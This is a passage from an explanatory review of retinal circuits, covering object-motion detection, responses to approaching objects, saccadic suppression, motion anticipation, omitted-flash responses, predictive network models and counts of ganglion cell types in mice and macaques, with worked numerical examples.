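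| 0 ms | 0 ms | Blocked | 60 ms (60 ms away) | Cell fires |
| 120 ms | 120 ms | Blocked | 60 ms (60 ms away) | Cell fires |
| 260 ms | 260 ms | Blocked | 200 ms (60 ms away) | Cell fires |

The independent background shifts at 60, 200 and 330 milliseconds. Both backgrounds shift three times, but only the matching one silences the cell. The scheme works only if shifts are fairly rare. If the background shifted every 80 milliseconds, the blocked periods would overlap and the cell would not respond to any object.

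In *A Retinal Circuit That Computes Object Motion*, Baccus, Ölveczky and colleagues (2008) looked for the cells that implement this model by recording from every class of interneuron in the salamander's inner retina and from its horizontal cells. The bipolar cells responded almost linearly, and their signals flipped when the stripes changed places. Rectifying and adding those signals reproduced the ganglion cell's voltage with a correlation of 0.65, nearly as high as the 0.71 between repeats of the same stimulus. This worked only with the fastest bipolar cells, as the slower ones gave an average correlation of 0.1.

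Among the inhibitory cells, only a polyaxonal amacrine cell had the right timing. It has a small receptive field but several axons that run for millimeters across the retina. When Baccus and colleagues injected current into single polyaxonal cells, the light responses of object-motion-sensitive cells fell by 17 percent on average, while other types of ganglion cell showed no such effect. This is stronger evidence than matching timing alone, because two cells can be active together without being connected.

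The inhibition seems to act on the bipolar cell's output terminals. Bipolar cells gave nearly the same voltage at the cell body whether or not the background moved in step, yet the ganglion cell's excitation fell by about half. Baccus and colleagues modeled this as a division:

g(t) = Σ N( b_i(t) / (1 + κ·a(t)) )

Here g is the ganglion cell's voltage, b_i is the signal in one bipolar subunit, N is the rectifying curve, and the sum runs over all the subunits. The amacrine signal a ranges from 0 to 1. The best fit had κ = 1.04, so full inhibition multiplies each bipolar signal by 1/2.04, or 0.49. Halving the input can silence the cell because it fires only when its voltage rises past a threshold. If a cell needs a rise of 10 millivolts to fire and the object causes a rise of 15, halving that rise to 7.5 prevents any spikes.

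The same timing can distinguish one moving object from another. Ölveczky and colleagues showed salamander retinas two objects moving along different paths. Cells covering the same object fired together, while cells covering different objects fired independently. A later stage could therefore group the cells by when they fire, without information about the objects' patterns.

In mice, selectivity for object motion begins before the ganglion cell. Kim, Soto and Kerschensteiner (2015), in *An excitatory amacrine cell detects object motion*, found that an unusual amacrine cell, which releases the excitatory transmitter glutamate, is sensitive to object motion and provides input to ganglion cells, including the W3 cell, the most common type in mice. Another amacrine cell, called TH2, responds quickly to motion of the whole image and helps keep W3 cells from firing. Ramakrishna, Jo and colleagues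 (2026), in *Population-level geometric filtering generates motion-coherence selectivity in the retina*, found that TH2 cells have a dense inner tree of dendrites that computes locally and sparse outer branches that add up signals over hundreds of micrometers. Mice and salamanders thus appear to use different cells to detect object motion.

### What counts as a moving object

In the 2003 experiments, cells described as firing "when an object moves against its background" responded about as strongly to a jittering disk on a plain gray background as to independent motion. The eye's drift over a motionless patterned plate on a blank wall would produce the same image, because the plate's texture would shift on the retina while the wall would provide no matching shifts. The cells would therefore signal motion even though the plate was still.

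Masking the surround has the same effect. If a gray card hides everything around the receptive field center, moving the whole scene excites the cell and nothing cancels the excitation. The mask has to be wide because suppression extends at least a millimeter. When the experimenters separated object and background with a gray ring 67 micrometers across, suppression was still almost complete.

An object can also move without triggering a response in the cell. When the eye follows a bird perfectly, the bird's image stays still on the retina while the background sweeps past. The image in the cell's receptive field center doesn't shift, so it doesn't excite the cell. Baccus and colleagues found that steps of the background alone changed the ganglion cell's voltage by only about 4 percent as much as steps of the object. When Ölveczky and colleagues moved object and background in opposite directions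 along exactly mirrored paths, the cells stayed suppressed, because the circuit depends on when the image speeds up, not on its direction.

The cells can also respond without motion in the center. They fired when the team measured their centers with spots that flashed once per second. More accurately, then, these cells respond to sudden local changes that the surroundings do not share. In natural scenes, where most backgrounds have texture, a moving object is a common cause of such changes.

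The response also depends on how long the motion has lasted. Ölveczky, Baccus and Meister (2007), in *Retinal adaptation to object motion*, found that it peaks when an object starts to move differently from its background, then fades over several seconds. A cell with this property is better suited to signaling that an object has started to move than to tracking it.

If people have object-motion cells, certain patterns should produce illusory motion. Ölveczky and colleagues suggested that these cells could explain the Ouchi illusion, in which a disk of short bars seems to float over a background of bars at right angles to it. Horizontal eye movements mainly shift the pattern in one region and vertical ones mainly shift it in the other, so the two regions move independently on the retina. The explanation remains tentative because *A paradoxical misperception of relative motion* (2024) reports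 that object-motion cells have not yet been found in primates.

### Approaching objects

As an object approaches, its image expands. In 2009 researchers described a mouse ganglion cell, PV5, that fires strongly when a dark spot grows but hardly at all when the spot slides sideways. As Gollisch and Meister explain, OFF bipolar cells excite PV5, and an amacrine cell driven by ON bipolar cells inhibits it.

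Suppose a dark spot slides sideways across the receptive field, darkening 4 subunits at its front edge and brightening 4 at its rear edge, each by 1 unit. The excitation from darkening and the inhibition from brightening cancel, so the cell does not fire. A growing dark spot darkens 4 subunits and brightens none, so the total is 4 and the cell fires.

PV5 cells still fire if the rest of the scene brightens while the spot grows. Suppose the other 16 subunits brighten by 0.3 units each. A cell that only measured overall dimming would total 4 − 16 × 0.3 = −0.8 and not fire. But if the inhibitory pathway responds only to brightening of at least 0.5 units, the total remains 4. The spot moving sideways still doesn't excite the cell, because its rear edge brightens each subunit by a full unit, which is above the threshold.

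The inhibition has to act on the ganglion cell itself. If it acted on single bipolar terminals, as it seems to do in the object-motion circuit, brightening at the rear of the spot could not cancel excitation from the front. The inhibition also has to arrive in time to cancel that excitation, although its route includes an extra cell. Gollisch and Meister suggest that a fast electrical synapse between the ON bipolar cell and the amacrine cell compensates for the delay.

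According to Meister, PV5 cells also respond to objects that suddenly appear, even though these objects don't make a mouse flee as approaching ones do. The arithmetic above gives the same result, since a dark spot that suddenly appears darkens some subunits and brightens none. The mouse must therefore get a more reliable signal by combining several types of ganglion cell.

More recent work suggests a broader and weaker preference for approaching motion. Meister notes that many ganglion cells respond more to a patterned surface that approaches than to one that recedes, and attributes this to rectified subunits in both the center and the surround. The order in which these subunits become active could produce the preference. For example, a ring that grows from the middle of the receptive field excites the center before it reaches the inhibitory surround. A shrinking ring crosses the surround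 first, so inhibition is already present when it reaches the center. Real surfaces are more complicated because they have texture everywhere, but the example shows how a preference for approach can arise without a dedicated pathway like that of PV5.

Frogs seem to use another method. Gollisch and Meister describe frog ganglion cells that fire in synchronized rhythms when a large dark patch expands. In his later account of the standard model, Meister sees no role for such oscillations in the retina, so the frog's response is either an exception or an effect the model does not yet explain.

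### When the eye jumps

About three times a second, the human eye makes a saccade, a rapid jump that sweeps the whole image across the retina. People seldom notice the sweep, and they are worse at seeing brief flashes around the time of a saccade. *Saccade suppression of displacements, but not of contrast, depends on context* (2022) reviews three explanations. The brain might use a copy of its command to the eye muscles to briefly shut down visual processing. The image after the saccade might mask the blur during it. Or the visual system might assume that the world has stayed still unless it gets strong evidence that it moved.

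The retina receives little input from the brain, so it has almost no access to the eye-movement command, but the sweep of the image across the retina is itself a strong stimulus. Gollisch and Meister report that spiking amacrine cells inhibit many types of ganglion cell during this sweep, perhaps through a circuit like the one for object motion. Even the mouse's ON direction-selective cells, which specialize in whole-image motion, can be suppressed when the motion is fast. Mani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *A circuit suppressing retinal drive to the optokinetic system*, traced this suppression to the same amacrine cell that helps to detect objects. This cell releases both glutamate and the inhibitory transmitter glycine.

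Other evidence suggests that the retina becomes less sensitive while its cells keep firing. In *Perceptual saccadic suppression starts in the retina* (2020), ganglion cells often fired vigorously when an image jumped as it would in a saccade, but responded less to a flash presented around the time of the jump. Changing the background texture altered this effect much as it altered people's ability to see flashes, both during real saccades and when the image jumped in front of a still eye. A plain change in brightness also reduced sensitivity. *Suppression without inhibition* (2022) argues that inhibitory cells need not cause this kind of loss. A strong response to the jump could instead leave a cell less able to respond to a flash soon afterward.

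After an image sweeps across the retina, different ganglion cells change their responses in different ways. *Neural sensitization improves encoding fidelity in the primate retina* reports that in macaque recordings, after one second of a moving texture, parasol cells became less sensitive, but midget cells became more sensitive to low contrast. In salamanders, a sudden shift in the periphery can make some ganglion cells switch from signaling mainly dimming to signaling brightening for a few hundred milliseconds.

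No experiment has yet measured how much of human saccadic suppression comes from the retina and how much from the brain. *Perceptual saccadic suppression starts in the retina* attributes a large part of it to image processing that begins in the retina. The close match between ganglion cells and perception supports this, but later visual areas also respond to the image motion and could add suppression that depends on texture in the same way. In *Dependence of perceptual saccadic suppression on peri-saccadic image flow properties* (2021), an edge sweeping past a still eye suppressed the perception of flashes much more than a real saccade over a uniform background did, so image motion alone can cause strong suppression. The weaker effect over a uniform background is harder to attribute to the retina, because little texture sweeps across it, and a signal from the eye-movement system may be responsible.

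## Motion anticipation and responses to a missing flash

Every circuit described so far works with old information. Photoreceptors are slow, and a flash takes 30 to 100 milliseconds to produce activity in the brain. The delay hardly matters for a still object, but it puts a moving one in the wrong place. If the image of a bar moves across the retina at 1 millimeter per second and ganglion cells respond after 60 milliseconds, then in that time the bar travels

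1 mm/s × 0.06 s = 0.06 mm, or 60 micrometers.

The cells that fire are therefore ones the bar has already passed. Johnston and Lagnado (2015), in *General features of the retinal connectome determine the computation of motion anticipation*, give the example of a professional tennis serve, which travels 3 to 4 meters during a delay of about 70 milliseconds. Players can still hit the ball, so the visual system must correct the error somewhere.

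*High Contrast Allows the Retina to Compute More Than Just Contrast* cites the flash-lag illusion as evidence of such a correction. When a stationary object flashes exactly level with a moving one, people see the moving object as already past it. The visual system can use the moving object's earlier path to make the correction, but a flash has no earlier path.

Berry, Brivanlou and colleagues (1999), in *Anticipation of moving stimuli by the retina*, found that the correction for visual delay begins in the eye, not in the visual cortex as had been suggested. In salamanders and rabbits, a moving bar set off a wave of firing among the ganglion cells, and the peak of the wave traveled close to the bar's leading edge or slightly ahead of it. Researchers call this motion anticipation. Johnston and Lagnado later found it in goldfish.

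The peak kept a roughly constant distance from the edge at speeds of about 0.1 to 1 millimeter per second. Without correction, a 60-millisecond delay would make the peak lag by 6 micrometers at the lowest of these speeds and 60 micrometers at the highest. The correction failed at higher speeds and shrank at lower contrast.

### How a falling gain moves the peak

Berry and colleagues explained the effect with two known properties of ganglion cells. The cells have wide receptive fields, so a bar starts to drive a cell well before it reaches the middle of the field. Their gain, the amount of firing per unit of input, also drops within a fraction of a second once the input becomes strong, whereas slower adaptation takes seconds or minutes.

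The numbers in this example are invented. The bar moves at 1 millimeter per second and each step lasts 60 milliseconds, so the bar advances 60 micrometers per step. The drive to the cell depends on where the bar was one step earlier, so it peaks when the edge is 60 micrometers past the center. The gain is 1/(1 + P/5), where P is the sum of the drive in all earlier steps.

| Step | Position of the bar's edge (micrometers from the center) | Drive | Gain | Response (drive × gain) |
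|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −120 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −60 | 4 | 0.83 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 4 | +60 | 10 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| 5 | +120 | 8 | 0.18 | 1.4 |
| 6 | +180 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.6 |
| 7 | +240 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.1 |

The falling gain makes the cell fire most at step 3, when the edge is exactly at the center, rather than at step 4, as it would with a constant gain. If the gain fell five times as steeply, as 1/(1 + P), the response would peak at step 2, when the edge is still 60 micrometers short of the center. Because all the cells along the bar's path behave alike, the most active ones at any moment would be 60 micrometers ahead of the bar, and a brain area that locates the bar by the most active cells would place it there.

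The same calculation reproduces the failure of anticipation at low contrast. At a tenth of the contrast, the drive is 0.1, 0.4, 0.8, 1.0 and so on, and the gain hardly falls. The response is 0.73 at step 3 and 0.79 at step 4, so the lag returns. Anticipation fails at high speeds for a different reason. No cell can respond before the bar enters its receptive field, and at 5 millimeters per second the bar travels 300 micrometers during the delay, so it may cross most of the field before the first signal arrives.

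A flashed bar drives all the cells near it at once, and those directly under it most strongly. When this mechanism lowers their gain, the response becomes shorter, but its peak doesn't move to the cells on one side.

### Where the correction happens

The gain has to fall, but that doesn't establish which cells are responsible. Souihel and Cessac (2021), in *On the potential role of lateral connectivity in retinal anticipation*, modeled the fall in both bipolar and ganglion cells and treated sideways connections as a separate source of anticipation. One obvious candidate for the site of the fall was the bipolar cell's output synapse, which weakens quickly during strong activity.

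Johnston and Lagnado tested this candidate in goldfish, first measuring the effect in 25 ganglion cells. The response to a dark bar flashed on the center of the receptive field peaked after 62 milliseconds. When a bar 160 micrometers wide crossed the field at 0.5 millimeters per second, firing peaked 46 milliseconds before the leading edge reached the center. Cells with wide receptive fields tended to show more anticipation, and field size accounted for 35 percent of the variation between cells. The three cells that showed none had the smallest fields. This pattern is expected if anticipation depends on early input from the edge of the field.

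Next they recorded only the excitatory current that reached the ganglion cell. If the bipolar synapses made the correction, this current would already peak early. In seven of nine cells it peaked 158 milliseconds after the edge reached the center, about as late as a simple linear calculation predicted. The other two were orientation-selective cells, which respond best to bars at a particular angle. So in most of these cells the correction happens after the bipolar cells release their transmitter.

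The remaining possible explanation was inhibition from amacrine cells onto the ganglion cell. Chloride ions carry much of this inhibition, so filling a cell with extra chloride through the recording electrode disrupts it. Unlike a drug in the bath, this method does not affect the rest of the retina. In six cells, the peak response moved from 18 milliseconds before the edge reached the center to about 210 milliseconds after. The delay after a flash stayed at about 64 milliseconds in the four cells tested, so the extra chloride had not simply slowed the cell down.

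The cell anticipates motion because excitation reaches it before inhibition does. As the bar enters the receptive field, excitation rises and the cell begins to fire. Inhibition then opens channels in the dendrites through which later excitation leaks away, so the cell responds less by the time the bar crosses the center. Johnston and Lagnado built computer models of three ganglion cells, each with about 3,000 randomly scattered synapses, roughly two inhibitory for every excitatory one. The models showed anticipation, but lost it when the researchers removed the inhibitory synapses. Because inhibition lies on every side, anticipation works for motion in all directions, without the one-sided wiring that direction-selective cells depend on.

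Another mechanism for anticipation uses gap junctions, the channels that connect some neurons electrically. Current from cells that the bar has already reached spreads to neighbors farther along its path. This raises the neighbors' voltage before their own input arrives, so they reach the firing threshold sooner. In mice, gap junctions connect the direction-selective cells that prefer upward motion to each other.

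In *Distinct inhibitory connectivity motifs could trigger distinct forms of anticipation in the retinal network*, Ebert and Cessac (2026) compared two model circuits to find a way to infer the mechanism of anticipation from a cell's responses. In one, amacrine cells inhibited ganglion cells directly, as in the goldfish, and the shift was largest for the slowest bars. In the other, amacrine cells inhibited the bipolar cells that excited them, so the bipolar cells also showed anticipation, and the shift was largest at one preferred speed. Berry and colleagues had recorded cells with both patterns, as well as cells whose lead barely changed with speed, so different ganglion cells may use different circuits. The evidence is indirect, because Ebert and Cessac adjusted their model by hand to match a single mouse cell that showed anticipation.

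Their basic model was linear up to the ganglion cell's output and still produced anticipation, so an early response alone is not evidence against an LN model. A filter that gives positive weight to recent light and negative weight to slightly older light also cuts off the later part of a response. The weakening of anticipation at low contrast is better evidence, because lowering the contrast multiplies an LN model's weighted sum by the same factor at every moment, without changing when it peaks. Ebert and Cessac's linear circuits did not reproduce this weakening. When they added S-shaped curves at the synapses onto ganglion cells, direct inhibition reproduced it, but inhibition of bipolar cells did not.

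Johnston and Lagnado calculated how seven goldfish cells should respond to a moving bar if they added up their responses to flashes at each position. The calculated voltage peaked 234 milliseconds after the edge reached the center, but the recorded voltage peaked 47 milliseconds before the edge got there. They had blocked spikes and other voltage-driven boosts in the dendrites during these recordings, so the shift came from the interaction of excitation and inhibition alone.

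### Reversals, and the primate retina

Anticipation works only while the motion continues. If a bar moving at 1 millimeter per second suddenly reverses when the activity peak is exactly on its edge, the ganglion cells keep responding to light from before the reversal for the next 60 milliseconds. In that time, the peak travels another 60 micrometers forward while the bar moves 60 micrometers back, which leaves them 120 micrometers apart.

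Salamander ganglion cells respond to such a reversal with a burst of nearly simultaneous spikes, which could alert the brain that the position signal has just become inaccurate. The retina need not compare a forecast with the outcome to produce this burst, even though it resembles an error signal. Ebert and Cessac note that gain-control models can also reproduce the responses to reversals and to the start of motion.

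Neuroscience News' *Retina Hardwired to Predict Path of Moving Objects* describes experiments by Michael Manookin, Fred Rieke and their colleagues, who concluded that circuits in the primate retina generate the information needed to predict a moving object's path. This differs from showing that the activity peak runs ahead of the object, because a cell could carry information about the object's speed, from which the brain could work out its next position, while the cell's peak activity lagged behind.

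### A response to nothing

A regular series of flashes is also predictable, but in time instead of space. In *Detection and prediction of periodic patterns by the retina*, Schwartz, Harris and colleagues (2007) presented such series to salamander and mouse retinas, then stopped abruptly. Some ganglion cells fired strongly after the last flash. They took longer to fire when the flashes had been further apart, so the burst came at a constant delay after the next flash was due. Cells also produced this omitted-stimulus response when a flash was missing from the middle of a series.

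Its timing is what makes it interesting. Many neurons fire when a stimulus ends, and a rebound of that kind requires no record of the rhythm. A straight line can separate the two cases:

L = a + m·T,

where L is the time from the last flash to the peak of the response, T is the period of the flashes, and a is a constant for the cell. If the slope m is 0, the cell fires at a fixed time after the last flash. If m is 1, it fires at a fixed time after the missing flash was due. At 16 flashes per second the period is 63 milliseconds, and at 6 per second it is 167. A cell with a slope of 1 therefore takes 104 milliseconds longer to respond after the slower series, and a cell with a slope of 0 takes no longer at all.

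Ebert, Buffet and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal pattern recognition in retinal ganglion cells is mediated by dynamical inhibitory synapses*, used this slope to look for the circuit. They placed mouse retinas on an array of 252 electrodes and showed series of 12 full-field dark flashes on a gray background. Each flash lasted 40 milliseconds, and the series ran at 6, 8, 10, 12 or 16 flashes per second. Of the 143 ON cells that fired in a broad peak after the series ended, 40 (about 28 percent) adjusted their timing enough to give a slope of at least 0.7, the team's threshold for a true omitted-stimulus response. These cells' responses to other stimuli fell into roughly four groups, so they did not belong to one cell type.

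Most of the 40 cells were silent during the series of flashes and fired only after it stopped. After the fastest series, the delay from the last flash to the peak of the response ranged from 142 to 483 milliseconds in different cells. In the slowest cells, several more flashes would have been due by then. Only the peak followed the rhythm of the flashes. The start of the response had an average slope of 0.39 and varied widely between cells, so the first spikes gave little information about when the missing flash should have come.

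The team then used strychnine to block inhibition by glycine. In the 12 cells tested, the average slope fell from 1.13 to 0.07, but the cells still responded. After the fastest flashes, the response came at about the same time as before, but after the slow ones it came much earlier. The cells now signaled only that the series had ended. Glycine-releasing amacrine cells therefore control the timing of the burst, while some other part of the circuit produces it.

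Twelve slow flashes last longer than twelve fast ones and darken the screen less on average. To test whether either difference explained the shift in response timing, Ebert and colleagues replaced the flashes with a single dim period that matched each series in length or in average brightness. The cells fired when the dim period ended, but with nearly the same delay in every case, so the shift needed repeated flashes.

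### How a tired synapse sets the time

Ebert and colleagues proposed that the timing comes from synaptic depression, the weakening of a synapse with use. In their model, an ON ganglion cell receives excitation from one ON pathway, slightly slower inhibition from another, and inhibition from an OFF amacrine cell that releases glycine.

The rebound comes from the two ON inputs, one excitatory and one inhibitory, which both fall during a dark flash. When the flashes stop, excitation recovers first, so the cell briefly has normal excitation but less inhibition than usual, and it fires. Dark flashes also excite the OFF amacrine cell, whose inhibition takes time to fade after the last flash and delays the ganglion cell's peak response. Stronger inhibition causes a longer delay.

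The flash rate controls the strength of this inhibition. A synapse stores its transmitter in small packets called vesicles, uses some of them whenever it is active, and needs time to replace them. If n is the fraction of vesicles available, then

dn/dt = k·(1 − n) − d·n,

where k is the rate of refilling and d is the rate of use, which rises with the amacrine cell's voltage. The two rates balance when

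n = k/(k + d).

The model uses k = 10 per second. If d averages 1.1 per second, n settles at 10/11.1, or 0.90. If d averages 4.3 per second, n settles at 10/14.3, or 0.70. These values roughly match the simulations, in which slow flashes weakened the inhibition by about 10 percent and fast flashes by about 30 percent. The synapse is nearly at full strength after a slow series and delays the rebound a lot, but a fast series partly depletes it, so the rebound comes earlier.

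When Ebert and colleagues fixed n at 1, so that the synapse no longer changed, the model's slope fell from 1.13 to about 0.3. With n fixed, the whole circuit reduces to an LN model with one filter. So an LN model can produce a burst after the last flash, but in this circuit it reproduces less than a third of the shift in timing.

The team also changed the flashes in two ways that kept the average brightness the same at every rate. In one version, they brightened the gaps between 40-millisecond flashes. The cells kept most of their shift. The slope was 0.74, compared with 0.89 for the ordinary flashes, and the difference was not quite statistically significant. In the other version, each flash lasted half the period. The cells still fired at the end, but the slope dropped to −0.13.

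The model behaves the same way in both cases, and the equation suggests why. Flashes of 40 milliseconds keep the screen dark for 24 percent of the time at 6 flashes per second and 64 percent at 16 per second. The OFF amacrine cell is much more active during the faster series, so its synapse weakens more. If each flash lasts half the period, the screen is dark for 50 percent of the time at every rate, so the synapse weakens by about the same amount and the delay doesn't adjust to the rate. Brightening the gaps has little effect because an OFF cell responds mainly to darkening.

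A depressing synapse also takes several flashes to reach its steady level. The model predicted that the slope would fall from 1.13 to 0.63 after 5 flashes instead of 12. In mouse cells it fell much less, from 0.84 to 0.69, and the delays at individual flash rates did not differ significantly after correction for five comparisons.

The evidence for glycine is stronger than the evidence for synaptic depression. Ebert and colleagues chose the synapse's settings by hand to give a slope of 1, so matching that slope doesn't test the model, which is also very flexible because it has 19 parameters. No available method can prevent a synapse's depression without also changing its strength, so nobody has tested the central claim directly. The glycine evidence is also limited, because strychnine blocks glycine receptors throughout the retina. Blocking GABA, the other main inhibitory transmitter, removed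 the shift in a few cells and the entire response in others, and the results varied between experiments.

In an earlier experiment in salamanders, the response survived when the experimenters blocked inhibition, as it did in mice. The experimenters checked only whether the salamander cells responded, so their result may not conflict with the mouse results, but it is unknown whether the salamander cells would have lost their timing.

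### A mechanism inferred from a fitted network

One earlier explanation was that ON bipolar cells oscillate and synchronize with the flashes, but later recordings from bipolar cells did not find the oscillations. Another came from Tanaka and colleagues (2019). In *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, they used a deep network, a model with several layers of simple units and many adjustable weights, that could predict how ganglion cells respond to a missing flash. They analyzed which units produced the effect and concluded that bipolar cells with different speeds converge on the same ganglion cell, and that the flash rate determines which of them contribute. All the inputs in this account are excitatory.

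The strychnine experiment does not fit that account, at least in mice, since a purely excitatory mechanism should not lose its timing when glycine is blocked. Virgili and Marre (2025), in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, use the case to warn that the network, like any universal approximator, can match the recordings well without its units corresponding to real cells. Marre co-authored the strychnine study and so is not a neutral judge, but the argument holds without that study. Ebert and colleagues more generously suggest that the units Tanaka and colleagues isolated may correspond to mixtures of bipolar and amacrine cells.

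The warning also applies to Ebert's model, though less so because the model is much smaller. A version with tiring bipolar synapses could still shift the response. The fit alone could not have ruled out that version, but the drug experiment and the tests with changed brightness are evidence against it.

### Is it prediction?

Researchers describe both effects as predictions, but the word can mean different things. A circuit might forecast, extracting a regularity from past input and signaling what should come next. It might compensate for a delay, so that its output matches the present instead of the recent past. Or it might simply have a rebound or cutoff whose timing depends on earlier input and happens to coincide with the next event under certain conditions.

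Motion anticipation is best described as delay compensation. The activity stays near the bar's edge, and the circuit extends the current motion by about the length of its own delay. The effect of contrast is evidence against a more general forecast. The correction is smaller for a faint bar than for a dark one, even though their future positions are equally predictable, because the bar's contrast sets the strength of the inhibition or drop in gain that produces the shift.

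The omitted-stimulus response in mice looks more like a rebound that depends on the preceding flashes than a prediction of the next one. A circuit that measured the interval between flashes should work whatever their length, but flashes lasting half the period abolish the response's adjustment to the interval. In the model, the synapse responds to the fraction of time the screen is dark, which indicates the interval only if all the flashes have the same short length. The need for several flashes is consistent with both explanations, because a predictive circuit would need a few intervals to detect the rhythm and a synapse needs a few flashes to weaken.

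Still, a brain area that received these spikes could use them to tell when a flash was missing, as long as the flashes were brief. This counts as prediction if prediction is defined by what a signal can be used for, though perhaps not if it is defined by how the circuit works.

Bullfrog experiments give better evidence of forecasting. In *Characterization of Predictive Behavior of a Retina by Mutual Information*, Chen, Chen and Chan (2017) used light pulses at irregular intervals and measured the mutual information between the spikes at one moment and the intervals before and after it. Mutual information is zero when knowing one quantity does not help in guessing the other. Because the retina is slow, one would expect spikes to carry the most information about an interval that has already passed.

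The team generated two kinds of interval series with the same mean, spread and correlation time. In the first kind, each interval depended only on the one before it, apart from random noise. In the second, the intervals also had momentum, so if they were getting longer, they tended to keep getting longer. For example, two series with a mean of 200 milliseconds might run 185, 190, 195 and 205, 200, 195. Without momentum, the best guess for the next interval is the same in both, because both have just reached 195. With momentum, it is about 200 for the rising series and about 190 for the falling one, a difference that only a circuit sensitive to the trend can use.

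The spikes were most informative about upcoming intervals only when the stimulus had momentum and a long enough correlation time. An LN model fitted to the same kind of data overestimated the delay and did not reproduce how the information extended into the future. However, the spikes carried only a very small part of the information in the stimulus, and the predictive part nearly vanished when the mean interval reached 200 to 250 milliseconds, about the same limit as for the omitted-stimulus response in this species.

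This result rules out a plain rebound with a fixed delay, but it does not require a circuit built to forecast. A cell whose firing depends on the difference between its last two intervals would carry the same information. History-dependent timing in the circuit can therefore produce output that works as a forecast when trends in the world continue.

### A network trained to look ahead

If prediction is one of the retina's purposes, a network trained only to predict should resemble a retina. Taylor, Zenke and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species*, tested this idea with a network of 400 model neurons. Each neuron sums weighted input from the last 125 milliseconds of a film and from the other neurons' spikes, and fires when its voltage passes a threshold. The film clips were 20 by 20 pixels and came from recordings of natural scenes,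 some with a moving camera and some with a still one.

A linear readout of each network's spikes had to reproduce either the current frame of the film or one up to 128 milliseconds in the future. Training reduced the squared error of each pixel plus a penalty for active connections, which stood in for the energy that synapses use. Only the target frame differed between networks, so any difference in their results came from it. Most of the reported results are for the network trained to predict 128 milliseconds ahead.

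In that network, 16 percent of the 287 active units produced an omitted-stimulus response after dark flashes at 12 per second. The response also appeared at 8, 16 and 20 flashes per second, and when a flash was missing from the middle of a series. Across the population, the response came later when the flashes were further apart. The network trained on the current frame produced no substantial omitted-stimulus responses.

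These units fired throughout the series and once more after it, whereas most of Ebert's mouse cells were silent until the flashes stopped. Their timing also arose differently, because the network has no depressing synapses, which weaken with repeated use. Many of the units had input weights that changed sign between recent and older light, and the threshold and reset of each model neuron explained much of the rest of the timing. Removing the connections between units made little difference except at 8 flashes per second. Depressing synapses are therefore only one possible source of the effect.

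The evidence on motion anticipation is weaker. Some units fired before a moving bar reached their receptive fields, and the population response of units resembling OFF parasol cells peaked ahead of the bar, much as in the recordings by Berry and colleagues. But there were few such units, and Taylor and colleagues call this result tentative. Removing the connections between units shortened the lead. A small share of the units also preferred one direction of motion, and on average the units fired slightly more when an object moved differently from its background.

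The team then compared the networks with ganglion cells from macaques, marmosets, mice and salamanders, using five sets of recordings made with natural images or films. For each network, they fitted an additional LN stage to predict each recorded cell's firing from the network's activity, and tested the predictions on images and clips left out of the fitting. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the actual firing, divided by the highest correlation that the noise in the cell's responses allowed.

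In all five sets, networks trained to predict the future matched the cells better than the one trained on the present, and this held for most individual cells. The best match came from networks trained to predict 56 to 128 milliseconds ahead, depending on the recordings. Since 128 milliseconds was the longest interval tried, the best value for some cells could be higher. The fits were somewhat worse for mice than for the other species.

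This range is close to the delays in a visual system, which supports the view that prediction compensates for them. An animal whose information is 60 milliseconds old must predict 60 milliseconds ahead to act on the world as it is now, and somewhat further to allow for the time its muscles take.

How strongly the comparison favors prediction over efficient coding depends on the efficient-coding model used. Taylor and colleagues tested only one, a network that encoded the present with one kind of energy penalty. Their predictive network also left larger gaps and overlaps between the receptive fields of each cell type than a real retina does. Some earlier efficient-coding models matched the retina better in this respect, though they did not include spikes. The team suggests training a network on both prediction and efficient coding.

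## How many types of ganglion cell there are, and which ones humans have

Most of the circuits described so far were found in salamanders, goldfish, rabbits and mice. Each circuit serves particular kinds of ganglion cell, so whether humans have it depends on which kinds the human retina contains. Researchers have counted those kinds by several methods and reached different totals.

### Four tests for a type

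Ganglion cells belong to one type if they have similar shapes, switch on similar genes, respond similarly to light, and together cover the retina evenly. This even covering is called a mosaic, and it lets every type receive the whole image. Researchers can also use it to catch sorting errors, because the cells crowd each other if two types are lumped together, and each group has gaps if one type is split in two.

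The coverage factor puts a number on this:

coverage = (cells per square millimeter) × (area of one cell's field in square millimeters)

A factor of 1 means the fields fill the retina without overlapping. In *The functional diversity of retinal ganglion cells in the mouse*, Baden, Berens and colleagues (2016) found an average factor of 2.0 across their groups of cells, which corresponds to an overlap of about 30 percent. One group of ON-OFF direction-selective cells had a factor of 7.7, about four times the average, as expected if the group contained all four ON-OFF types.

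Goetz, Jessen and colleagues (2022), in *Unified classification of mouse retinal ganglion cells*, checked how well the tests agree. They recorded from 1,859 cells one at a time, mostly while flashing spots of 12 sizes, and sorted the cells into 42 types by their responses. They then examined the shapes of 136 cells and the active genes of 103. In 30 of the 32 types they could compare, cells with the same light response were more alike in shape than ganglion cells in general. This is a weak test, but ten types passed it by a factor of more than ten. Many types also matched a single cluster in a large gene-expression survey.

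The tests sometimes group cells differently. Three ON types with different preferred directions fell into the same gene cluster. Baden and colleagues found that two types of large cells called alpha cells have smaller "mini" counterparts with nearly the same light responses. Light responses alone would have merged the large and small cells, but only the large ones carry a certain marker protein, and the two sizes form separate mosaics. Goetz and colleagues also found that types with similar responses often had quite different shapes or gene expression. The tests are therefore better for sorting cells into types than for working out which types are closely related.

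### The counts

Before 2016, anatomists distinguished 15 to 20 types of mouse ganglion cell by shape. Baden and colleagues recorded from more than 11,000 cells with a dye whose glow tracks activity, and sorted about 5,000 ganglion cells into 32 groups. Some groups covered the retina several times over, so the researchers put the true number of types near 40.

Kim, Peterson and colleagues (*Origins of direction selectivity in the primate retina*, 2022) injected a tracer into macaque brain areas that receive the optic nerve. The tracer traveled back to the eye and revealed the shapes of the ganglion cells. The review *Retinal Ganglion Cells* counts types by gene expression, and *Functional diversity in the output of the primate retina* (2024) counts them by light response.

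| Species | Evidence | Types of ganglion cell |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | Shape, before 2016 | 15–20 |
| Mouse | Light responses (Baden and colleagues) | At least 32, probably about 40 |
| Mouse | Light responses, with checks on shape and genes (Goetz and colleagues) | 42 |
| Mouse | Gene expression | About 45 |
| Macaque | Shape (Kim, Peterson and colleagues) | 19 |
| Macaque, outside the fovea | Gene expression (*Retinal Ganglion Cells*) | 18 |
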